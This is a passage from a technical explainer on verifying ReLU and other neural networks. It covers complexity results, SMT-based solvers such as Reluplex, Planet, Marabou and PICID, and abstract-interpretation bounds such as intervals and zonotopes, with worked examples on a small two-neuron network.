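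These constructions need negative weights. If no weight after the first layer is negative, the network computes a convex function, which always reaches its maximum over a box at a corner. The small network meets this condition, and its outputs at the four corners are 2, 2, 0 and 0, so its maximum is 2. Checking all 2^d corners takes time of the form f(d)·N^c, so verifying an upper bound on the output of such a network over a box is fixed-parameter tractable.

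### Narrow networks

The width of a network is the largest number of neurons in any hidden layer. *Iterated Narrow Networks* shows that verifying feedforward networks is NP-complete even at width 4. The proof builds a network that simulates a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape and can run any algorithm.

The network stores a stretch of tape as a single number in base 4, using the digit 1 for the tape symbol 0 and the digit 3 for the tape symbol 1. The tape 1, 0, 1 becomes 0.313 in base 4, which is 0.859375. Numbers that start with the digit 1 lie between 1/4 and 1/2, and those that start with 3 lie between 3/4 and 1. A ReLU network is continuous, so it can output 0 on the first range and 1 on the second only if there is a gap between them. Multiplying by 4 and subtracting the first digit removes that digit, so the next symbol comes first.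 For example, 4 · 0.859375 − 3 = 0.4375, which is 0.13 in base 4.

An input box also contains numbers with the digits 0 and 2, which do not encode any tape. The network uses one of its four values as a flag, which becomes positive as soon as the simulation reaches an invalid digit and never returns to 0. The flag must be 0 in the output set, so these inputs cannot count as counterexamples. Deciding whether a machine accepts some input within T steps is NP-complete if T is at most polynomial in the size of the problem, and a chain of copies of the network simulates those T steps.

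Verification takes polynomial time at width 1 and is NP-complete at width 3. Width 2 is an open problem. *Iterated Narrow Networks* concludes that the computation needed for verification grows with depth and not with width. This agrees with the region count when the number of inputs d is fixed, since n^(L·d) is polynomial in the width n and exponential in the depth L. But if the number of inputs can grow, verification is NP-hard even with a single wide layer.

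### Richer properties

More complicated properties often add little difficulty. Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, show how to reduce any combination of linear inequalities, joined by "and", "or" and "not", to the question of whether one output can be at least 0. The new network is larger only in proportion to the length of the property. For example, a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0 both hold exactly when

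−ReLU(−a) − ReLU(−b) ≥ 0

because each term is 0 if its condition holds and negative if it fails. Properties that alternate between "for every" and "there is" may be harder, and Sälzer and Lange leave their exact complexity open.

### Curved activation functions

The proof that reachability is in NP relies on linear programs, which a curved activation function rules out. Suppose the activation is z². Since

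a·b = ((a + b)² − a² − b²) / 2

the network can multiply, and reachability then includes the question of whether polynomial equations have a real solution. The equation x² = 2 has solutions, but none is a fraction that we could write down as a certificate.

The existential theory of the reals, written ∃R, is the class of problems that reduce to deciding whether any real numbers satisfy a given combination of polynomial equations and inequalities. Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow (2024), in *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class*, explain that ∃R contains NP and lies within PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Most researchers think ∃R is probably larger than NP, but nobody has proved it. The survey includes a result by Wurm that reachability is ∃R-hard for many common non-linear activations. If ∃R is larger than NP, verification for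 these networks is not in NP, so some counterexamples have no short certificate of any kind.

It is unclear whether any algorithm can always decide the problem for networks that use sigmoid or tanh, two popular activations. Both functions involve the exponential function. The sigmoid, σ(z) = e^z / (1 + e^z), has values between 0 and 1, and tanh is a similar function with values between −1 and 1. Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication, comparisons and quantifiers. He asked whether this remains true if statements may also use the exponential function. His question has been open since the 1950s, and Bollig still lists it as open in 2026.

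Isac and colleagues connect it to verification. They consider networks that may use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a rarer function called NLReLU, which is ln(1 + max(0, z)). Verifying these networks is decidable if and only if the answer to Tarski's question is yes. One direction is simple: we can replace each y = σ(z) by the equation (e^z + 1)·y = e^z and give the result to Tarski's algorithm, if there is one. For the other direction, the activations must be able to express logarithms. For x between 0 and 1,

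σ⁻¹(x) − 2·tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x) = ln x

because all the other logarithms cancel. Logarithms then give exponentials, by exchanging input and output, and products, since ln(a·b) = ln a + ln b.

This second direction needs NLReLU. For networks with only sigmoid and tanh, Isac and colleagues show that a positive answer to Tarski's question would make verification decidable, but they do not show the converse. Verification might therefore be decidable for these networks even if the answer is negative. It is known to be decidable for networks with a single hidden layer of sigmoids.

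Allowing a small error makes the problem decidable, which avoids the open question. In the version that *Iterated Narrow Networks* studies, the verifier must answer yes if some output comes within δ of the target set and no if every output stays more than 2δ away. In between, either answer is acceptable. This version is still NP-complete for sigmoid, tanh and other common smooth activations, even at width 6.

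Modeling computer arithmetic exactly can also make verification harder. Isac and colleagues cite a proof that verifying quantized networks, which store each number in a few bits, is PSPACE-hard if the properties being checked can refer to those bits.

### Networks that run repeatedly

A controller may apply the same network many times, with each result affecting the next input. *Iterated Narrow Networks* studies the simplest case, in which the output of a width-4 ReLU network becomes its next input. Does any starting point in the input set ever reach the output set? The complexity depends on the limit T on the number of steps:

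- If the length of the problem's description grows in proportion to T, the question is NP-complete.
- If the description gives T as a binary number, it is NEXP-complete. NEXP is the counterpart of NP with exponential instead of polynomial time. Thirty binary digits can express a limit of a billion steps, so even running the network once can take exponential time.
- If there is no limit, the question is undecidable, which means that no algorithm answers it correctly for every network.

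The unlimited problem is undecidable because networks can simulate Turing machines. An algorithm for it would determine whether any given program eventually halts, which Turing proved no algorithm can do. The simulation relies on multiplying by 4 at each step, which enlarges small differences between inputs. The paper conjectures that step-limited verification is easier for networks that never enlarge differences, but does not prove it.

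A recurrent network takes a sequence of inputs and carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from one to the next. Siegelmann and Sontag showed that recurrent networks can simulate every Turing machine. Bollig instead proves undecidability using probabilistic automata, which move randomly between finitely many states as they read a word. The hidden state stores the probability of being in each state, and one ReLU layer updates these probabilities exactly for each letter. No algorithm can decide whether some word gives an automaton at least a certain chance of ending in an accepting state, so none can decide whether some input sequence gives a recurrent network a score of at least 1/2. If the sequences have a maximum length, the problem is decidable because we can write out the repeated layers as a feedforward network.

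Verification can also be undecidable for graph networks, even when they don't run for an unlimited number of steps. A message-passing network takes a graph as input and updates the numbers at each node using those at neighbouring nodes. On one fixed graph, a message-passing network that adds up its neighbours' values and uses ReLUs is an ordinary feedforward network, so verification is still in NP. But a property may concern all graphs, of any size. Sälzer and Lange's *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks* (2022) shows that verification is then undecidable for some kinds of input and output conditions and decidable for other, less expressive ones. For a range of conditions in between, it is not known whether verification is decidable.

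### Results by restriction

Rows that do not mention an activation function concern ReLU networks.

| Restriction or change | Complexity | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of ReLUs | polynomial time | Sälzer and Lange |
| Fixed number of inputs and of hidden layers | polynomial time | Froese and colleagues |
| One hidden layer, any number of inputs | NP-complete | Sälzer and Lange |
| L hidden layers, with the number of inputs as parameter | W[L]-hard | Froese and colleagues |
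| One input, any number of layers | NP-hard | Froese and colleagues |
| Maximum output within any factor | NP-hard | Froese and colleagues |
| Width 4, any number of layers | NP-complete | *Iterated Narrow Networks* |
| Many common non-linear activations | ∃R-hard | Wurm, in the survey by Schaefer and colleagues |
| ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU together | decidable if and only if the answer to Tarski's question is yes | Isac and colleagues |
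| Common smooth activations at width 6, with error tolerance | NP-complete | *Iterated Narrow Networks* |
| Width 4, repeated without a step limit | undecidable | *Iterated Narrow Networks* |
| Recurrent network, sequences of any length | undecidable | Bollig |
| Message-passing network, some properties of all graphs | undecidable | *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks* |

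## How does an SMT solver verify a network?

An SMT solver splits the reachability problem into cases, as the hand calculation did, but it tries to rule out many cases at once. General-purpose SMT solvers can handle only very small ReLU networks. In 2017, researchers published two solvers designed for networks, Reluplex and Planet. Reluplex puts off splitting for as long as it can, while Planet splits more readily and uses each failed case to rule out as many others as it can.

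### Boolean search and linear arithmetic

Every SMT solver contains a SAT solver, a program for Boolean problems such as 3SAT. Despite its name, a SAT solver can answer either SAT or UNSAT. It assigns true or false to one variable after another:

- If only one literal in a clause can still be true, the solver makes it true. This step is unit propagation.
- If nothing more follows, the solver guesses the value of another variable.
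- If the assignment makes a clause false, the solver works out which guesses caused this, adds a clause that forbids the combination, and goes back to change a guess. This step is clause learning.

If the solver reaches a contradiction that does not depend on any guess, the answer is UNSAT.

The DPLL(T) design, named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland, connects a SAT solver, which cannot do arithmetic, to a theory solver that can. The T stands for the theory, which for ReLU networks is linear arithmetic over the real numbers. The SAT solver treats each linear inequality as a variable that is true or false, and passes the inequalities it currently assumes to be true to the theory solver, which checks whether they have a common solution. If they don't, the theory solver returns a conflict, a set of assumptions that cannot all hold, and the SAT solver adds a clause that forbids that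 combination.

The simplest way to give a ReLU to such a solver is to write out its two phases:

(z ≥ 0 and h = z) or (z ≤ 0 and h = 0)

The SAT solver then chooses a phase for each neuron, and the theory solver checks the linear program that results.

To prove that y stays below 2.5 in the small network, the solver looks for an input with y ≥ 2.5. Both z1 and z2 lie between −2 and 2, so h1 and h2 lie between 0 and 2. If we keep these bounds but drop the ReLU constraints, y can reach 4, so the solver has to choose phases:

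| Phases assumed | Result | Learned clause |
|---|---|---|
| none | y can reach 4 | none |
| neuron 1 inactive | h1 = 0, so y = h2 ≤ 2: conflict | neuron 1 is active |
| neuron 1 active, neuron 2 inactive | h2 = 0, so y = h1 ≤ 2: conflict | neuron 2 is active |
| both active | y = 2·x1 ≤ 2: conflict | no phases left, so UNSAT |

Three conflicts are enough to rule out all four phase combinations, because the conflict with neuron 1 inactive covers both phases of neuron 2. The next conflict occurs while neuron 1 is active, but the contradiction depends only on h2 = 0 and h1 ≤ 2, not on neuron 1's phase. The learned clause can therefore omit neuron 1.

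Short clauses are much more useful than long ones. With n neurons, a clause that mentions k of them rules out 2^(n−k) of the 2^n combinations of phases, so a clause about one neuron rules out half of them and a clause about all n rules out only one. If the theory solver always returns the full list of phases as the conflict, the SAT solver may have to try all 2^n combinations, each with its own linear program.

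General-purpose solvers run into this problem. Katz and colleagues tested four of them on eight simple queries about two ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of four hours per query. Yices and MathSAT each answered two, and CVC4 and Z3 answered none. Katz and colleagues attribute these results to the lack of direct support for ReLUs and the use of exact arithmetic, which is slow. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) report in *PICID* that CVC5, the successor to CVC4, solved no ACAS Xu query within two hours in preliminary experiments.

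### The simplex method

Reluplex avoids most of the splitting by changing the theory solver. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs that can take exponential time but is usually fast in practice.

The simplex method gives every variable a current value, a lower bound and an upper bound. It also keeps a list of equations, the tableau, which expresses some of the variables in terms of the others. The variables on the left-hand sides are called basic, and the rest non-basic. For the small network, the tableau can start as

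z1 = x1 + x2
z2 = x1 − x2
y = h1 + h2

with z1, z2 and y as the basic variables. All values start at 0, which satisfies the equations but may violate some bounds. The algorithm then repairs the violations using two operations:

- An update changes the value of a non-basic variable and recalculates the basic variables, so that the equations still hold.
- A pivot solves one of the equations for a different variable and substitutes the result into the others. A basic variable and a non-basic one thereby swap roles, but no values change.

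If a non-basic variable is out of bounds, the solver only needs to update it. If a basic variable is out of bounds, the solver must first pivot it with a non-basic variable that can still move in the direction needed to correct it. If there is no such variable, the linear program has no solution. In the last row of the table above, for example, the tableau contains y = 2·x1. When x1 is at its upper bound of 1, y is 2 and cannot rise to 2.5.

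### Reluplex: repairing ReLUs without choosing a phase

Reluplex represents each ReLU by two variables, its input z and its output h. Linear equations connect z to the previous layer and h to the next one. Reluplex handles the constraint h = max(0, z) separately and directly, so it does not give the SAT solver a choice of two phases for every neuron at the start.

Simplex temporarily lets variables violate their bounds, and Reluplex also lets pairs violate their ReLU constraint. Reluplex repairs the bounds first. Once they all hold, it picks a pair with h ≠ max(0, z) and either sets h to max(0, z) or sets z to h. If the variable being changed is basic, it pivots first. The change may push other variables out of bounds, and Reluplex then repairs those. If every bound and every ReLU constraint holds, the current values are a counterexample.

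Suppose the query is y ≥ 1.5. To keep the tableau small, this version leaves out the auxiliary variable that Reluplex adds for each equation. The values change as follows:

| Step | x1 | x2 | z1 | h1 | z2 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Raise y to its lower bound | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Repair neuron 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
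| Lower x2 to its upper bound | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

1. At the start, y is 0, which is too low. It is basic, so Reluplex pivots it with h1, which turns y = h1 + h2 into h1 = y − h2. It then raises y to 1.5, and h1 follows.
2. All bounds now hold, but z1 is 0 and h1 is 1.5, which violates the ReLU constraint of neuron 1. Reluplex pivots z1 with x2 to get x2 = z1 − x1 and z2 = 2·x1 − z1. It then sets z1 to 1.5, which also changes x2 to 1.5 and z2 to −1.5.
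3. Now x2 is above its upper bound of 1. Increasing x1 would lower it, so Reluplex pivots x2 with x1 to get x1 = z1 − x2 and z2 = z1 − 2·x2. It then sets x2 to 1, which makes x1 equal to 0.5 and z2 equal to −0.5.

Every bound and both ReLU constraints hold, so the answer is SAT, with the counterexample (0.5, 1). Running the network on this input confirms that y = 1.5. Reluplex found this counterexample without splitting on either neuron. The one from the hand calculation, (1, 0), is also valid.

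### Splitting when repairs keep failing

Repairs alone cannot prove that a property holds. For the query y ≥ 2.5, repairs can lead to x1 = x2 = 1, with z1 = h1 = 2, z2 = 0 and h2 = 0.5, which violates neuron 2's constraint. Raising z2 to 0.5 increases x1 to 1.25, and bringing x1 back to 1 lowers z1 to 1.5, so neuron 1 violates its constraint instead. No sequence of repairs can succeed, because the query has no solution.

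Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each ReLU and splits the query only when a ReLU's count reaches five, a threshold that Katz and colleagues chose by experiment. The split creates two cases, one with z ≥ 0 and the other with z ≤ 0.

Bound tightening makes many of these splits unnecessary. Each equation in the tableau limits the variable on its left-hand side. If the equation is x = c1·v1 + c2·v2 + ..., the solver computes the smallest possible value of x from the lower bounds of the variables with positive coefficients and the upper bounds of those with negative coefficients. If this value is higher than the current lower bound of x, it becomes the new lower bound. The solver tightens upper bounds the same way, with the roles reversed.

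In the example, the equation h1 = y − h2 gives

h1 ≥ 2.5 − 2 = 0.5

An inactive neuron outputs 0, so neuron 1 must be active. Similarly, h2 is at least 0.5, so neuron 2 must be active too. Then y equals 2·x1, which is at most 2, so the query has no solution. Bound tightening proves the property without any splits, whereas the DPLL(T) search above needed three conflicts.

Tightening takes time, so general-purpose solvers often use it sparingly. Katz and colleagues found that it was worth the time for networks. After Reluplex had split on about 10% of the ReLUs, tightening often fixed the phases of all the others. For a network with 300 ReLUs, splitting on 30 gives at most 2^30 cases, or about a billion, while splitting on all 300 gives up to 2^300.

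The solver also uses the bounds to decide how far to backtrack after a contradiction. Suppose Reluplex has made eight nested splits and finds a variable whose lower bound is above its upper bound. If the contradiction already follows from the first five splits, the solver can undo the last three at once, because changing the phases of those three neurons would not remove it.

Reluplex can also avoid a split if a neuron is almost stable. If the lower bound of z is just below 0, Reluplex can raise it to 0 and treat the neuron as active. Any counterexample it then finds is genuine, because raising the bound only narrows the search. But if it finds none, the original query may still have a solution in the part it left out.

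### Why Reluplex is sound and complete

Katz and colleagues prove that the algorithm is sound and complete in exact arithmetic.

When the solver answers SAT, its final values are provably a real counterexample. A pivot rewrites the equations without changing their solutions, and an update always keeps the equations satisfied. Bounds can only become tighter, so values within the final bounds are also within the original ones. The final values therefore satisfy the original equations and bounds as well as the ReLU constraints.

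The proof that UNSAT answers are correct shows that the search never loses a solution of the original query. Bound tightening keeps every solution, because the new bounds follow from the equations and the old bounds. A split also keeps every solution, because each one has a value of z that is either at least 0 or at most 0, so at least one of the two cases contains it. The simplex method never reports a case as infeasible if it contains a solution. So if every case ends in a contradiction, the original query has no solution.

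One strategy that always finishes is enough to prove completeness. Reluplex could split on every ReLU first, as in the hand calculation, and then solve each linear program with a pivoting rule that guarantees termination, such as Bland's rule. The strategy that postpones splits also finishes, because it limits the number of repairs before each split and no branch of the search can split on the same ReLU twice.

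The actual program uses floating-point numbers for speed, so these proofs do not cover its rounding errors.

### Planet: learning from failed cases

*Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) appeared within months of *Reluplex*. It presented Planet, which uses the SAT solver to choose each neuron's phase. Planet also supports max-pooling neurons, which output the largest of their inputs and are common in image classifiers. Such a neuron has one phase for each input that could be the largest.

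Before the search, Planet computes lower and upper bounds for every neuron. It then replaces each ReLU with a relaxation made of three linear inequalities and uses linear programs to tighten the bounds. These programs include the query, which can fix phases early. In the example, y ≥ 2.5 again forces h1 and h2 to be at least 0.5, so Planet can fix both neurons as active before the search begins.

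If the bounds don't settle the query, the search repeats these steps:

1. The SAT solver applies unit propagation and clause learning to the phases chosen so far.
2. Planet passes the neurons' bounds through the network to see whether these phases force any others. This takes time proportional to the size of the network, much less than solving a linear program.
3. A linear program checks whether the chosen phases are possible. It treats neurons with a chosen phase exactly and uses the relaxation for the rest.
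4. If the linear program has no solution, Planet learns a clause. If it has one and some phases are still open, the SAT solver guesses another. If it has one and every phase is fixed, the answer is SAT, because no relaxed neurons remain.

A conflict in step 3 may involve only a few of the chosen phases. Planet finds these with elastic filtering. It gives each neuron with a chosen phase a slack variable, which measures how far the solution may violate that phase, and minimizes the total slack. It then removes the slack variable with the largest value and solves the linear program again, repeating this until the program has no solution. The phases of the neurons whose slack variables were removed are enough to cause the conflict, so the learned clause includes only those neurons.

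If neuron 1 is active and neuron 2 is inactive, still with y ≥ 2.5, then h2 must be at least 0.5 because h1 is at most 2. Neuron 2 therefore needs a slack of 0.5, while neuron 1 needs none. Once Planet sets neuron 2's slack to zero, the linear program has no solution, and the learned clause is "neuron 2 is active", the same short clause as in the DPLL(T) search.

Planet also learns clauses from linear programs that have a solution. For networks with only ReLUs, it minimizes the sum of the outputs of all neurons whose phase is not yet fixed. If the minimum is above 0, at least one of these neurons must be active. In the example, the minimum of h1 + h2 is 2.5, which gives the clause "neuron 1 or neuron 2 is active".

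*A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) compares Planet and Reluplex. Both analyse conflicts, but Planet assigns phases explicitly, while Reluplex works with neurons whose phase is not yet fixed. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) adds that Planet's relaxation is tighter than Reluplex's, but that it has no heuristic of its own for choosing which neuron to split.

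Ehlers's experiments suggest that the relaxation contributed more than the search. He trained a network to predict whether two vehicles would collide and generated 500 queries about it. On their own, Yices and the commercial optimizer Gurobi were too slow to be practical. When he added Planet's linear inequalities to their input, Gurobi became slightly faster than Planet on most queries, though Yices was still slower. Good bounds therefore helped even solvers with no other techniques specific to neural networks. The comparison does not show that the SAT solver was useless, because Gurobi is highly optimized and Planet used a simpler linear programming library.

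Planet's running time also depended heavily on the size of the input set. For one handwritten "3", Planet proved in 1 minute and 47 seconds that changing the pixels by up to 8% of the intensity range could not make the network classify the image as a "4". For changes of up to 12%, it found no answer in four hours. In that run it learned long clauses, which rule out few combinations.

### Marabou

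Marabou (2019) is the successor to Reluplex. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes the original version as a new implementation of the Reluplex algorithm with its own simplex engine. It supported ReLUs and maximum functions but made little use of the network's layered structure. Version 2.0 fundamentally changed both the search and the bounds.

For the search, a method called DeepSoI replaced Reluplex as the default. The name refers to the "sum of infeasibilities", a single number that measures how badly the current values violate all the constraints. Reluplex repairs one ReLU at a time, which may break another, whereas DeepSoI tries to reduce the total violation. For a ReLU whose values satisfy h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, the violation can be measured as

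h − max(0, z)

which is 0 exactly when the ReLU constraint holds. In the small network, the two violations add up to y minus the network's true output for the current x1 and x2. With y ≥ 2.5 and a true output of at most 2, the total can never fall below 0.5. For y ≥ 1.5, it can reach 0, and the values are then a counterexample.

DeepSoI uses a partly random search to look for a total of 0, repeatedly solving linear programs over a relaxation of the network. Failing to reach 0 does not prove that no solution exists, so Marabou still has to split, and it splits on the ReLU that has had the largest effect on the total. Wu and colleagues report that DeepSoI consistently outperforms Reluplex in practice and is certain to find a counterexample eventually if one exists.

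Version 2.0 also has a component that reconstructs the network's layers from the equations and computes bounds by abstract interpretation. It does this every time the search reaches a new case and passes the tighter bounds back to the solver.

Other changes make each step faster. Marabou adds a variable a = h − z for every ReLU, with a ≥ 0. The solver can then choose the active phase by setting the upper bound of a to 0, or the inactive phase by setting the upper bound of h to 0. A split therefore changes only bounds and adds no equations, so the solver need not rebuild its tableau. This cut the running time of the simplex engine by more than half. Marabou 2.0 can also divide a query among several processors, handle more than ten kinds of non-linear function, and produce a certificate for an UNSAT answer.

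Wu and colleagues compared the new version with an early one on 745 queries from four applications. The new version was at least twice as fast on 428 of them and at least ten times as fast on 263. Typical peak memory use fell from 604 to 57 megabytes.

In 2024, Wu and colleagues were still working on adding full clause learning, a standard part of an SMT solver, to Marabou.

### Clause learning in 2025 and 2026

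PICID, the solver by Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, adds this missing part by connecting Marabou to CaDiCaL, a modern SAT solver. Isac and colleagues argue that most network verifiers either mix Boolean and arithmetic reasoning completely or separate them so strictly that little information passes between them. PICID uses the standard design, called CDCL(T) when it includes conflict-driven clause learning. CaDiCaL searches over the phases, and Marabou acts as the theory solver.

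PICID derives its clauses from proofs. When Marabou finds that a case has no solution, it can combine the equations and bounds into a single contradictory inequality. PICID traces each bound used in that combination to its source. If the bound came from a split, PICID adds the corresponding phase to the conflict. If it came from tightening, PICID traces the bounds it was derived from in the same way, until only splits and the original query remain. PICID also tries to remove bounds that the contradiction doesn't need, using a variant of an algorithm from *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025).

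In the case with neuron 1 active and neuron 2 inactive, the contradiction is

2.5 ≤ y = h1 + h2 ≤ 2 + 0

The bound h1 ≤ 2 follows from the input range, and only h2 ≤ 0 comes from a split. PICID therefore derives the clause that neuron 2 is active, which Planet finds by solving additional linear programs.

Isac and colleagues compared PICID with a version of Marabou that writes proofs in the same format. On queries that both solved, PICID was on average 2.3 to 5 times as fast when the answer was UNSAT, depending on the benchmark. Results were mixed when the answer was SAT. On a set of image classifiers, PICID without parallel processing found 25 counterexamples, while Marabou found 36. These results fit the purpose of learned clauses, which rule out cases with no solution but don't point directly to a counterexample.

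Learned clauses can also save work across queries. To find the largest distance ε at which a classifier is robust around an example, a verifier checks one distance after another on the same network, usually starting from scratch each time. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, add a component to Marabou that keeps learned clauses between queries. They prove that a clause from one query is still valid for another if the new input set and unsafe set both lie inside the old ones, because a combination of phases ruled out for the larger sets is also ruled out for the smaller ones.

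For the small network, the clause "neuron 1 is active" from the query y ≥ 2.5 is also valid for y ≥ 2.7, or for a smaller square of inputs. It is not valid for y ≥ 1.5, because the input (0.9, −1) gives y = 1.9 with neuron 1 strictly inactive. Elsaleh and colleagues measured speed-ups of up to 1.9 times on three kinds of task, including the search for the largest ε.

Despite these gains, SMT-style solvers are not the best-performing verifiers. Marabou came second in the 2023 edition of VNN-COMP, the annual competition for network verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools, and Marabou is not among them. The winner, α,β-CROWN, computes bounds on graphics processors and splits cases only when the bounds are not tight enough. NeuralSAT, which combines clause learning with fast bounds, came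 fourth.

The experiments with PICID show a similar gap. Of 180 ACAS Xu queries, the proof-producing version of Marabou solved 127 and PICID solved 137, or 155 with 16 processor cores. NeuralSAT solved all 180. Isac and colleagues attribute the difference to NeuralSAT's fast approximate methods for computing bounds. PICID leaves these out because their results are hard to turn into detailed proofs.

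## How does abstract interpretation bound a network's outputs?

Abstract interpretation provides the fast approximate bounds that NeuralSAT uses and PICID leaves out. Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced the method in 1977 to analyse ordinary programs. It computes with whole sets of values, so a single pass through a network covers every allowed input without choosing a phase for any neuron.

### Enclosing a set of values

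The exact set of values that a layer can take may have as many pieces as there are combinations of phases. Abstract interpretation replaces this set with a simpler one that contains it. The abstract domain determines which shapes the simpler set can have. *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman et al., 2018) compares three domains on the four points (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2). The smallest box around them contains nine points with whole-number coordinates, the paper's zonotope contains seven, and its polyhedron, whose sides may slope in any direction, contains five. Polyhedra fit most closely but are the slowest to compute with.

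An abstract transformer takes a shape through one step of the network and produces a new shape. Write γ(a) for the set of points in shape a, and f(S) for the set of all outputs f(x) with x in S. A transformer f# for the function f is sound if

f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(f#(a)) for every shape a

where ⊆ means "lies inside". If we take any point in the old shape and apply f, the result is in the new shape. The new shape may also contain points that f never produces.

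If every step has a sound transformer, so does the whole network. Suppose that g follows f and that both f# and g# are sound. Then

g(f(γ(a))) ⊆ g(γ(f#(a))) ⊆ γ(g#(f#(a)))

The first inclusion holds because f# is sound and adding inputs to g never removes outputs. The second holds because g# is sound. We can repeat this argument for any number of layers, so it is enough to prove soundness once for each kind of step. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) presents a tool that finds such proofs automatically.

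To check a property, the verifier encloses the input set X in a shape and applies the transformers in order. The final shape contains the whole reachable set, so the property holds if this shape doesn't overlap the unsafe set U. If they overlap, the verifier returns "unknown".

### Intervals

The simplest domain is the box, which gives every neuron a lower bound l and an upper bound u. An affine step bounds each weighted sum from the bounds of its terms, as Reluplex's bound tightening does. For a whole layer it is convenient to write each interval as a centre c = (l + u)/2 and a radius r = (u − l)/2. The affine step is then

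new c = W·c + b
new r = |W|·r

where |W| is the table of weights without their signs. The ReLU step turns [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. Papers on neural networks usually call this method interval bound propagation.

In the small network, z1 and z2 lie between −2 and 2, so h1 and h2 get the range [0, 2] and their sum y gets [0, 4].

The true maximum of y is 2, half of this upper bound, although the interval of each hidden neuron is exact. The error comes from adding the two intervals as if the neurons were independent. An output of 4 would need z1 = 2, which happens only at the input (1, 1), and z2 = 2, which happens only at (1, −1).

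### Straight lines around a ReLU

A better domain has to express how neurons depend on each other. Affine steps are easy to handle, because substituting one linear expression into another gives a linear expression. Stable ReLUs are also easy, because h is either always z or always 0. For an unstable ReLU, where l < 0 < u, we can enclose the graph of h = max(0, z) between straight lines.

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u):

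h ≤ u·(z − l) / (u − l)

The ReLU never goes above this bound in either phase. If z is at most 0, then h is 0, and the right-hand side is at least 0 because z ≥ l. If z is at least 0, then h is z, and we need z·(u − l) ≤ u·(z − l), which simplifies to z ≤ u and is therefore true.

The ReLU also satisfies h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z. Together with the upper line, these inequalities describe a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), the smallest convex region that contains the graph. Planet uses this triangle relaxation in its linear programs. For l = −2 and u = 2, the upper line is h ≤ 0.5·z + 1, which allows h to be as large as 1 at z = 0, although the true value is 0.

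In general, the gap at z = 0 is −u·l/(u − l), so it depends heavily on the bounds. If l were −0.1 instead of −2, the gap would shrink from 1 to about 0.1. Tight bounds on early layers therefore tighten the relaxations of later layers.

Some methods allow only one lower line. They can use

h ≥ α·z

for any slope α between 0 and 1. If z is negative, α·z is at most 0, and if z is positive, α·z is at most z, so in both cases the line stays on or below the ReLU.

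### Zonotopes

A zonotope expresses each value as a centre plus multiples of shared symbols e1, e2 and so on, each ranging from −1 to 1. Zonotopes are the same shapes as in the geometry problem above. If two neurons depend on the same input, the same symbol appears in both expressions and may cancel when a later layer combines them.

The analysis handles affine layers exactly. In the notation of *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026), v is the vector of centres and M the matrix of coefficients. A layer with weights W and bias b replaces v with W·v + b and M with W·M. A neuron's range is its centre plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients.

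An unstable ReLU needs an enclosure that is itself a zonotope. The triangle isn't one, because every zonotope is symmetric about its centre. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) derives a parallelogram instead:

1. Take the lower line h = λ·z, for some slope λ between 0 and 1.
2. Raise a parallel copy until it reaches the point (u, u). This takes a shift of u·(1 − λ).
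3. The raised line must also stay on or above the point (l, 0), which requires λ ≤ u/(u − l).
4. A larger λ makes the parallelogram thinner, so choose λ = u/(u − l).

The raised line is then the upper line of the triangle. A new symbol records the unknown position between the two lines:

h = λ·z + μ + μ·e_new, with μ = −u·l / (2·(u − l))

As *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) notes, each unstable ReLU adds one symbol. In the small network, both ReLUs have λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.5:

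- x1 = e1 and x2 = e2
- z1 = e1 + e2 and z2 = e1 − e2
- h1 = 0.5·z1 + 0.5 + 0.5·e3
- h2 = 0.5·z2 + 0.5 + 0.5·e4
- y = 1 + e1 + 0.5·e3 + 0.5·e4

The centre of y is 1 and the coefficients add up to 2, so the range is [−1, 3]. The symbol e2 has cancelled, which lowers the upper bound from 4 to 3.

The lower bound is worse than the interval bound of 0. A sum of two ReLUs is never negative, but the parallelogram's lower side allows negative values of h, such as h = −1 at z = −2. Since both enclosures are sound, a verifier can compute both and keep their intersection, [0, 3].

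AI2 was the first verifier to apply abstract interpretation to networks of realistic size. It handled each ReLU differently, by splitting the zonotope at z = 0, applying one phase to each part, and enclosing the two results in a new zonotope. The parts are not usually zonotopes, so both the split and the join can add error. AI2 could also keep several zonotopes instead of joining them, which let it prove stronger properties but took more computation.

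Gehr and colleagues tested AI2 on 20 image classifiers, the largest a convolutional network with 53,000 neurons. One property allowed 84 bright pixels of a handwritten "8" to become brighter independently. With 64-bit pixel values, this allows more than 10^1154 images, and AI2 proved in a single run that a convolutional network classifies all of them as an "8". On networks with at least 1,200 neurons, AI2 finished within minutes, while Reluplex took hours for the same properties. However, AI2 is not complete, unlike Reluplex. The properties were also fairly mild because only already bright pixels could change.

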